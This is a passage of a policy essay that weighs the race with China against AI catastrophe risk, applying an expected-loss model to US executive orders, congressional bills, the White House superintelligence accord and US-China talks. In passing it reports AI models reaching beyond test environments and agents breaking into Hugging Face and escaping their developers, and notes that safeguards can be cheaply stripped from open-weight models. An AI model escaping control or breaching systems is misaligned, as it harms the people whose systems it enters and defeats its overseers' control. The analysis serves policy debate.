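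The recommendation contains no sum of money, no safety conditions and no account of what Americans would lose if China developed the technology first. Leaving out the risk of catastrophe makes any gain in speed look good. In the worked example, a crash programme that raised the American chance of being first from 80% to 85% would lower the expected loss only if the home risk of catastrophe, which starts at 10%, stayed below about 11.6%. Haste could therefore add very little risk before the programme did more harm than good, and counting the danger of war would lower the limit further.

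### Dominance as policy, with safety research inside

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The new order mentioned Biden's safety rules only as barriers to innovation. It directed agencies to identify actions they had taken under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy, and it required a plan within 180 days for carrying the policy out.

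*America's AI Action Plan* came out in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". It proposes more than 90 actions, mostly to remove regulation, build data centres and export American technology. It treats losing the race as an economic and military loss, on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the benefits. The plan also includes several provisions of the kind that safety advocates propose.

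- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, should start a programme on interpretability, control and robustness.
- CAISI, as the Safety Institute had become a month earlier, should evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- Laboratories with federal funding should have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

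The practical case for the DARPA programme is that developers don't fully understand why their models produce the answers they do, which makes AI hard to use in defence, where a mistake can kill people. Schmidt's commission made the same argument in 2021. But the plan sets no budget for the programme, and the administration could carry out most of the other 90 actions without starting it.

On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which calls for the worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and "governance models". The US had no governance model of its own, and the administration was working to prevent the states from writing theirs. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation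 and Security* (2026), says the order was meant to spare developers the cost of complying with many inconsistent rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how much attitudes to regulation had changed since 2023, when OpenAI itself was asking for licences for powerful models.

Trump's nearest equivalent to a Manhattan Project was the Genesis Mission of November 2025. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, opens by stating that America is in a race for global technology dominance. According to Priyadarshini (2025), in *Trump Launches "Genesis Mission" to Fast-Track America's AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, the administration presented it as the most ambitious science effort since the Manhattan Project. The commission had wanted a project to build AGI, but the Genesis Mission's purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific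 discovery.

The National Security Strategy, which the White House published in early December 2025, says little about AI. It calls for American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to drive the world forward. It treats China largely as an economic competitor and doesn't mention an AI catastrophe. Days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

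That deal is hard to reconcile with a high L. With L/D at 0.3, a day of American lead is worth nearly $1 trillion at the ceiling price. If the government's share came to $10 billion a year, that would make up for losing about 15 minutes of lead, or about three hours at Chevalier's much lower price for a life. Either Trump's officials thought the sales would barely reduce the American lead, as people who want China to depend on American chips argue, or they valued the lead far less than the word "dominance" suggests.

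### The Pentagon's answer

The Department of War (the Defense Department until Trump renamed it) published its own AI strategy in January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the armed forces that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. This is the closest any of these documents comes to stating the trade-off outright. The strategy also calls for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

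Hegseth gives no figures, so nobody can check the claim. For the example safety measure, it would be true only if L/D were above about 0.43. But the strategy is about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, not how fast companies build it, so the losses on both sides are smaller than L and D. The strategy is also hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, which had argued six months earlier that unreliable AI was a reason for the military to hold back. The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003 support the Action Plan, since an army gains little by quickly adopting a system it then can't trust.

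### Testing returns as security

The administration's policy changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

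The order opens with the familiar claim that America leads in AI because of its talent and its refusal to "stifle" innovation with regulation. It then acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security problems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws and directs the budget office to look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect them, but it provides no new funding.

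The order focuses on losses from cyberattacks. It doesn't name China, and it describes "adversaries" as stealing American technology. It doesn't address AI acting against its developers' intentions, which Biden's order and memorandum both covered. The accompanying fact sheet refers to a balance between innovation and national security, which implies a trade-off, but it also promises that the "best and safest" technology will reach users rapidly.

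The order's thirty days would probably slow American development very little, because companies can keep using the model for their own research, as they can during the pre-release tests that Wilson defends. If the order stopped development for the whole month, it would lower the US chance of being first by about 3.3 percentage points, slightly more than a one-point cut in risk could justify with L/D at 0.3.

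The order rules out any mandatory licence, but the administration may now require one in practice. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August the White House met the leading developers and produced a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which it has kept private. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the framework is in effect a licensing system without authority from Congress, because Trump now decides when companies may release powerful models and who gets them early. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes approval before release as the administration's current approach. If these accounts are right, an administration that campaigned against safety rules has a stricter system for releases than Biden's, and the public can't see the standards a model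 must meet.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, a reporter asked Trump at his golf resort in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he allowed that the government could "put guardrails" on AI, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who he said were raising things that wouldn't happen. He also thought winning would help deal with the risks.

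Taken literally, the slogan means that L equals D. Even then, at today's lead, the government should accept about nine days of delay to lower its own risk by one point.

The idea that winning makes AI safer is a claim about b, and Biden made a version of it in 2024. But even if the rival's risk is twice the home risk, Trump would also need a high L to reject the example measure.

L depends on what China would win, which the slogan doesn't specify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The News International that Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg see the race mainly as an economic one, whereas Amodei worries about authoritarian control. If China won only an economic race, L/D would be perhaps 0.1 or 0.2, and nearly all the measures discussed so far would be worth the delay they cause. Amodei's fear of dictatorship is a better reason to repeat Trump's slogan than fear of losing market share.

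Sixteen days later, Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
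3. An independent outside auditor.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The document Trump signed also said that companies should make sure their models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways. This brought back the issue of loss of control, which the June order had left out. Three of the signatories had disclosed incidents in which their models had reached beyond test environments.

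The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only a start. (Trump also ordered agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In federal documents since then, the phrase can refer to an ordinary chatbot.)

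The administration followed up in October by creating a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early December the six companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

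These audits seem worth doing even to someone who takes the slogan literally. On Alexander's figures, they would delay developers by about three days at most. A three-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers the home risk by about 0.1 percentage points when L/D is 0.3, or about 0.35 points when L equals D. Whether auditors can achieve that depends on what they are allowed to see and whether anyone has to act on their findings, and the accord is vague about both.

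### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen worry more about American companies coming to rely on cheap Chinese models than about China building superintelligence first. Their investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

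The chairmen cite Huawei as a precedent. A House committee warned about the company's network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because users can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. They also note that Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with state support, and that some of their new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

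The $5 billion is the closest thing to a price for L in any of these documents, although it comes from an earlier mistake with a different technology. It is about $15 per American, whereas an L/D of 0.3 implies a loss of $3 million per American. If removing Chinese AI cost a hundred times as much as removing Huawei's equipment, L/D would still be only about 0.00015. Dependence on Chinese models would be expensive and annoying, but it can't by itself justify accepting a noticeable risk of catastrophe to stay ahead.

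The report's evidence on hacking is more serious. The chairmen say that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model from Zhipu, better known as Z.ai, with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity.

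Any group with a downloaded model could carry out attacks like these, so American safety rules would do little to stop them. Resilience would help more, and the recommendations include sharing threat information, strengthening defences and finding out which models are running where.

The main recommendation, to build an American alternative, fits badly with the rest. If users can strip the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars, they can do the same to an American one of similar ability. An American model would remove the dependence on Beijing and any hidden behaviour that Chinese developers had trained into theirs, but not the danger of misuse. The idea still has support in Congress. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese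 ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans want Trump to back low-cost American models for economic security.

The chairmen say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through fake accounts and proxy networks. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the US would lose less of its lead. That helps the case for slowing down, but the chairmen treat the finding only as a reason to punish the copying.

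### Three bills and the China objection

Any bill that limits American developers faces the objection that China would not be bound by it. Congress has three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which has become law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would slow development, and the objection matters more for those that would slow it more.

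Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers only the largest developers and asks them for transparency, independent evaluation and prompt reports of serious incidents. Obernolte rejects the objection that such rules would help China overtake the US. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, he says the bill will both protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the country the global leader in AI. He is probably right about a bill that asks this little, since it is likely to slow developers by a few days. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, still sets no binding federal safety standards.

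Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Because the rule would delay sales but not research, the objection that it would help China take the lead in AI is weak. However, the rule would also do little about dangers that arise before release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, is the only one of the three that deals with those dangers directly. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow or how much a developer puts into building them, and could require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The China objection to such a bill is serious. A limit on growth that delayed American developers by two months would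 have to cut the home risk by about 2.5 percentage points at today's lead, the same test that applies to Amodei's 60–90-day waiting period. With an 18-month lead, a cut of 0.4 points would be enough.

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft, unlike Amodei's proposal, doesn't tie these limits to how far ahead the United States is. But CAISI, which would set the limits, already tests Chinese models and publishes how far behind they are, so it would have the best public estimate of the lead. It could relax the limits when the lead was short. Congress could write that into the bill, which would answer the objection better than a general promise to stay ahead.

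A more immediate problem is that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then the lead might be much longer or gone, and AI might already be doing most AI research. The Commerce Secretary could, however, order emergency halts almost at once.

### What changed between administrations

| Document | Loss it stresses | Place of safety | Main requirement or request |
|---|---|---|---|
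| Commission on AI, 2021 | Military and technological leadership | Condition of leadership | $32 billion a year for research |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Harms from AI | Main purpose | Mandatory reports on large models |
| National Security Memorandum, 2024 | Both | Condition of leadership | Voluntary tests |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Losing the race to AGI | None | A crash programme, no sum given |
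| Executive Order 14179, 2025 | Dominance | Barrier to remove | Review of Biden's rules |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Economic and military leadership | Mostly a cost, but useful for defence | Deregulation; unfunded safety research |
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | Technological and economic leadership | None | Nothing specific on safety |
| Department of War strategy, 2026 | Moving too slowly | Secondary to speed | New models within 30 days |
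| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Cyberattack and theft | To balance against innovation | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Model failures and misuse | A task for the companies | Outside audits, without legal force |
| House report, 2026 | Dependence and cyberattack | Mainly a problem with Chinese models | American open models |

The biggest change was in what the government required of companies. Biden legally required them to submit reports. Trump repealed that requirement and put little in its place for over a year, then built a voluntary system that may in practice give him more control over releases than Biden ever had. Trump's officials also prefer to talk about security, which sounds like part of winning, while Biden's talked about safety. This matters because "security" covers hackers, spies and terrorists more naturally than it covers a model that escapes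 from its developer. Alignment returned to a White House document only after a summer of such escapes.

The substance of policy changed much less. Both administrations wanted America to lead, relied on the same small institute in the Commerce Department for testing, worried about theft, and wanted more reliable AI for the armed forces. CSIS sees a growing consensus, at least among the states and abroad, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, and the September 2026 accord has much in common with that view. Partisan argument about AI safety has been much more heated than these differences justify, at least for measures that cause only a few days' delay.

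The documents differ more on whether to involve China. Schmidt's commission wanted commitments from Beijing on nuclear weapons and AI, and Biden obtained one. The Action Plan treats international bodies mainly as places to counter Chinese influence. In October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). If China would have accepted a testing rule like the one in the worked example, his refusal costs Americans about $24 trillion at the ceiling prices with L/D at 0.3, and more if winning in AI really is decisive.

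## How China's government treats the same trade-off

Americans lose something from Trump's refusal to cooperate with China only if China would have agreed. China's answer would depend on how much its government wants to reach advanced AI first and how much it fears a catastrophe. Both also affect how dangerous it is for the United States to slow down on its own.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

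Most of the Chinese government's visible effort goes into spreading AI through the economy. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald report that 260 Chinese hospitals use DeepSeek and that China has 18 fully automated port terminals and 27 more under construction. Automated ports don't need frontier models, though, so they are better evidence of China's industrial policy than of its plans for AGI.

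China's chip purchases are stronger evidence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bessent remarked on a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that Washington lets it buy. He linked this to China's attempt to build its own chips, where he thinks it is many years behind. A government rushing to build AGI would probably buy every chip it could get. But a government that expects a long race might also order few, because it doesn't want to depend on a supplier Washington can cut off.

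Some Chinese policy writers also judge AI by what it does for ordinary industries. After Trump ordered agencies to call the technology "super intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao replied that renaming it would not fix its weak effect on productivity outside the technology sector (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

Several companies have larger ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented superintelligence as the company's goal and said Alibaba would add to the $53 billion it already planned to invest. The spending alone is weak evidence of that goal, because Alibaba's data centres also serve its cloud customers. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), gives more direct evidence. It reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's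 chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may also underrate the risk of losing control of AI, since AI that stops near human level is easier to contain.

Zhou Li's September 2026 essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance* describes an escalating race between models and a narrowing gap with the United States. Zhou's three Chinese examples, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, all have open weights. A company that expected its next model to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to give away that model's weights. But releasing weights is a good way for a company that is behind to win users, and it could stop once it was ahead.

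This evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with state support, but that the state has not organised a crash programme. That gives the United States more room to delay than the gap between American and Chinese models implies. If the lack of a crash programme makes a Chinese win as unlikely as an 18-month American lead would, the cut in home risk needed to justify a two-month delay falls from about 2.5 percentage points to 0.4.

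American claims about a decisive advantage might persuade China to change course. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from about mid-2025, argues that officials in Beijing know about these claims but have probably not thought through the implications. If they came to believe that American companies were close to AGI, they might race harder or even move against Taiwan.

### What official texts say about catastrophe

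China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan is mostly about international cooperation and access to AI for developing countries, though it also calls for risk assessment and testing. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could cover loss of control, but they could instead deal mainly with fraud, privacy and forbidden content.

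The clearest warning about catastrophe appeared two weeks later in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) begins with familiar dangers, such as faked recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and military software that escalates a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan then says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no country can manage these risks alone.

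Qing Yuan never suggests slowing down. The essay calls for red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but also for room to experiment and the full release of AI's economic value. Zhong Yan (2026) had taken the same position in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, in a commentary on the journal's website titled *Who Takes the Blame for AI That May Escape Control?* Zhong Yan treats loss of control as a real risk and quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, but insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer.

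Some Chinese leaders also fear that AI threatens Party rule. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued this in September and called for more control, according to Hyams (2026) in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*. (Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that supports AI guardrails.) Rules that protect the Party may slow Chinese developers a little, but a model that follows them by never criticising the government can still escape from its developer.

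It is also unclear whether concern about AI catastrophe has spread widely. Klaassen and McDonald cite a survey in which students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among existential risks, far behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Many of China's future officials and engineers may come from this group.

### How far to believe the warnings

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a post by jacquesthibs. That is good evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss the subject openly, but weaker evidence that policy has changed. The post notes that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.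 The lines Qing Yuan quotes from Xi Jinping mention safety and control but not human survival.

The warning was deliberate. On 27 November the journal's website published Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which repeats the passage word for word.

A country that is behind in AI has a reason to exaggerate its caution. Chinese warnings cost almost nothing to publish, and if they persuaded the United States to accept a two-month delay, China's chance of being first would rise from 20% to about 27%. Looking responsible also improves China's reputation. Zhong Yan blames the Hugging Face attack on American neglect of safety and asks the world's leading AI companies, most of which are American, to be prudent.

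But *Qiushi* is an odd place for a bluff, because it is published mainly for Party members. The essay also contains no request for Washington to slow down, which a writer with that aim would presumably have included. Suppose Americans had put the chance that China would join a pause at 10%. If a Chinese government willing to pause had an 80% chance of allowing such an essay and an unwilling one had a 40% chance, the essay should raise their estimate to about 18%.

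Actions would be much better evidence of the Chinese government's caution than more essays, if they required a government that was only pretending to be careful to give up something it wanted. For example, China could require tests before its companies use a dangerous model internally, forbid them to release the model's weights, or let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

### How China's fears change the American calculation

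An AI catastrophe would kill Chinese citizens as surely as Americans, so the Chinese government has as much reason as the US government to rate D high. The higher it rates D compared with L, and the more likely it thinks a catastrophe is, the safer it becomes for the United States to hold back.

Roussel and colleagues' model gives an idea of the size of this effect. As the laggard, China can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 53% by racing while the United States pauses. It then avoids losing in an extra 33% of cases but bears the risk of catastrophe, r, in the 53% that it wins. It therefore joins the pause if

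0.53 × r × D > 0.33 × L

which means that r has to be above about 0.62 × L/D. The table gives this threshold, and then how likely the United States must think China is to pause before it should pause itself. Each column uses the L/D of the country that is deciding. The last column keeps the model's 15% risk from racing.

| L/D | Risk above which China joins a pause | Chance of China pausing above which the US should pause |
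|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | any |
| 0.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 64% |
| 1 | 62% | never |

If China doubled its estimate of D, its L/D would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and it would join a pause at a risk of 19% instead of 37%. The 19% figure is near the top of the range Zhong Yan quotes from Hinton. If Washington's L/D is 0.3, the 18% estimate from the *Qiushi* example is enough to justify an American pause, but at 0.6 it falls far short. A model with only two choices is too crude to settle the matter, but it shows why modest changes in what each side expects can change the outcome of a race that resembles a stag hunt.

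In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) argues that the world needs to make China "properly scared" of AI. The table supports this only if what China fears is a catastrophe. Fear of American dominance raises L and makes China less willing to pause. An American official who warns Beijing about extinction and then promises to win the race may therefore cancel out the warning.

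### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, because the meeting had made AI part of a more practical strategic dialogue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, however, called the summit's new trade and investment boards "a management device" and noted that the hardest questions, including AI, advanced chips and export controls, seemed to remain outside the room.

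The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the governments then arranged their first official AI talks since Trump returned to office. According to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026), Trump wrote on 24 September, the day he received Xi in Washington, that the technology would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is".

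At the summit, the US and China agreed to set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports a cooler response from Beijing.

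None of this slows either country's developers, but the incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. If a nuclear war would kill half of all Americans, lowering its chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $1.4 trillion at the ceiling prices. However, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. A government may also hesitate to report an accident that reveals how advanced its companies are.

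Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This extends the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. China's record of the meeting adds little detail. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

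Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He sees no conflict between this and the military agreement, and there is little, because neither country has to slow its AI research to keep a human in charge of a missile. A limit on frontier development would be harder to reconcile with keeping the lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

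### What inspectors could check

The military promise is almost impossible to verify, because a weapon that needs a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and either country could change the software in minutes.

Limits on frontier AI would be easier to check, because training and research at that scale need many chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, compare power use with the work a company has declared, and rerun small parts of a training run to check the company's records. Hyams cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, so there are fewer places to inspect than in the United States. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so inspectors would need access to data centres there. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a better algorithm, or a company secretly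 using chips meant for serving customers to do research.

An agreement can be worthwhile even if verification is imperfect. Suppose both countries cut their research compute to a quarter, which halves their speed under the square-root rule used earlier, and the slower pace lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. With a 7.5-month lead and L/D at 0.3, Americans' expected loss falls from 15.4% of D to 10.7%.

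Suppose China secretly uses twice its allowance, and its own risk stays at 10%. It gains about a fifth of a month on the United States every month. If American inspectors find out after a year, the lead has shrunk by 2.5 months and the expected loss is 14.2%, still slightly lower than with no agreement. The agreement leaves Americans worse off only if the cheating goes unnoticed for more than about 16 months. If China hides a tenth of its normal research compute instead of a quarter, that limit rises to about three years.

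If an intelligence explosion made AI research ten times as fast, the 16 months would shrink to about seven weeks, and inspectors might need longer than that just to agree on what they had found. An agreement is therefore much easier to enforce if it starts before AI takes over most AI research.

### Why a deal might fail

States have broken agreements like this before. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. The treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet case is a strong argument against relying on promises but a weaker one against a deal with inspectors.

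Chip controls may be a bigger obstacle to a deal than cheating. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of destroying trust with repeated export controls, and says this has held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The Cairo Review essay also argues that the controls prevent an international safety regime. But on Alexander's figures, dropping them could reduce the United States' lead by 8 to 17 months, which is more than its current lead. An American government that cares about L can't give up that much in return for a promise. It might offer to relax the controls gradually as China opened its data centres to inspection, though chips already sold would stay in China if the deal collapsed.

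Each side may also misread the other's interest in talking. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's wish for AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Someone who believes this has little reason to make concessions, and the same is true of Americans who regard Chinese warnings as a trick to slow them down.

A deal on the speed of development would also do little about models that anyone can already download. To reduce misuse, China would have to restrict open weights, which Zhou describes as a main strength of Chinese companies. China would give up a commercial advantage by doing this, whereas the leading American companies already keep their best models closed.

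Qing Yuan accepts that a full consensus is unlikely soon and proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on most of these would barely change the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the trust it creates might come too late. Reporting software flaws would be a more useful place to start. Qing Yuan complains that countries have no common rules for this, and that in 2026 the lack of rules delayed the response to flaws in open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries. Shared reporting would protect people in both countries without slowing either country's AI research, although both governments' spies would have to give up some of the flaws they use against each other.
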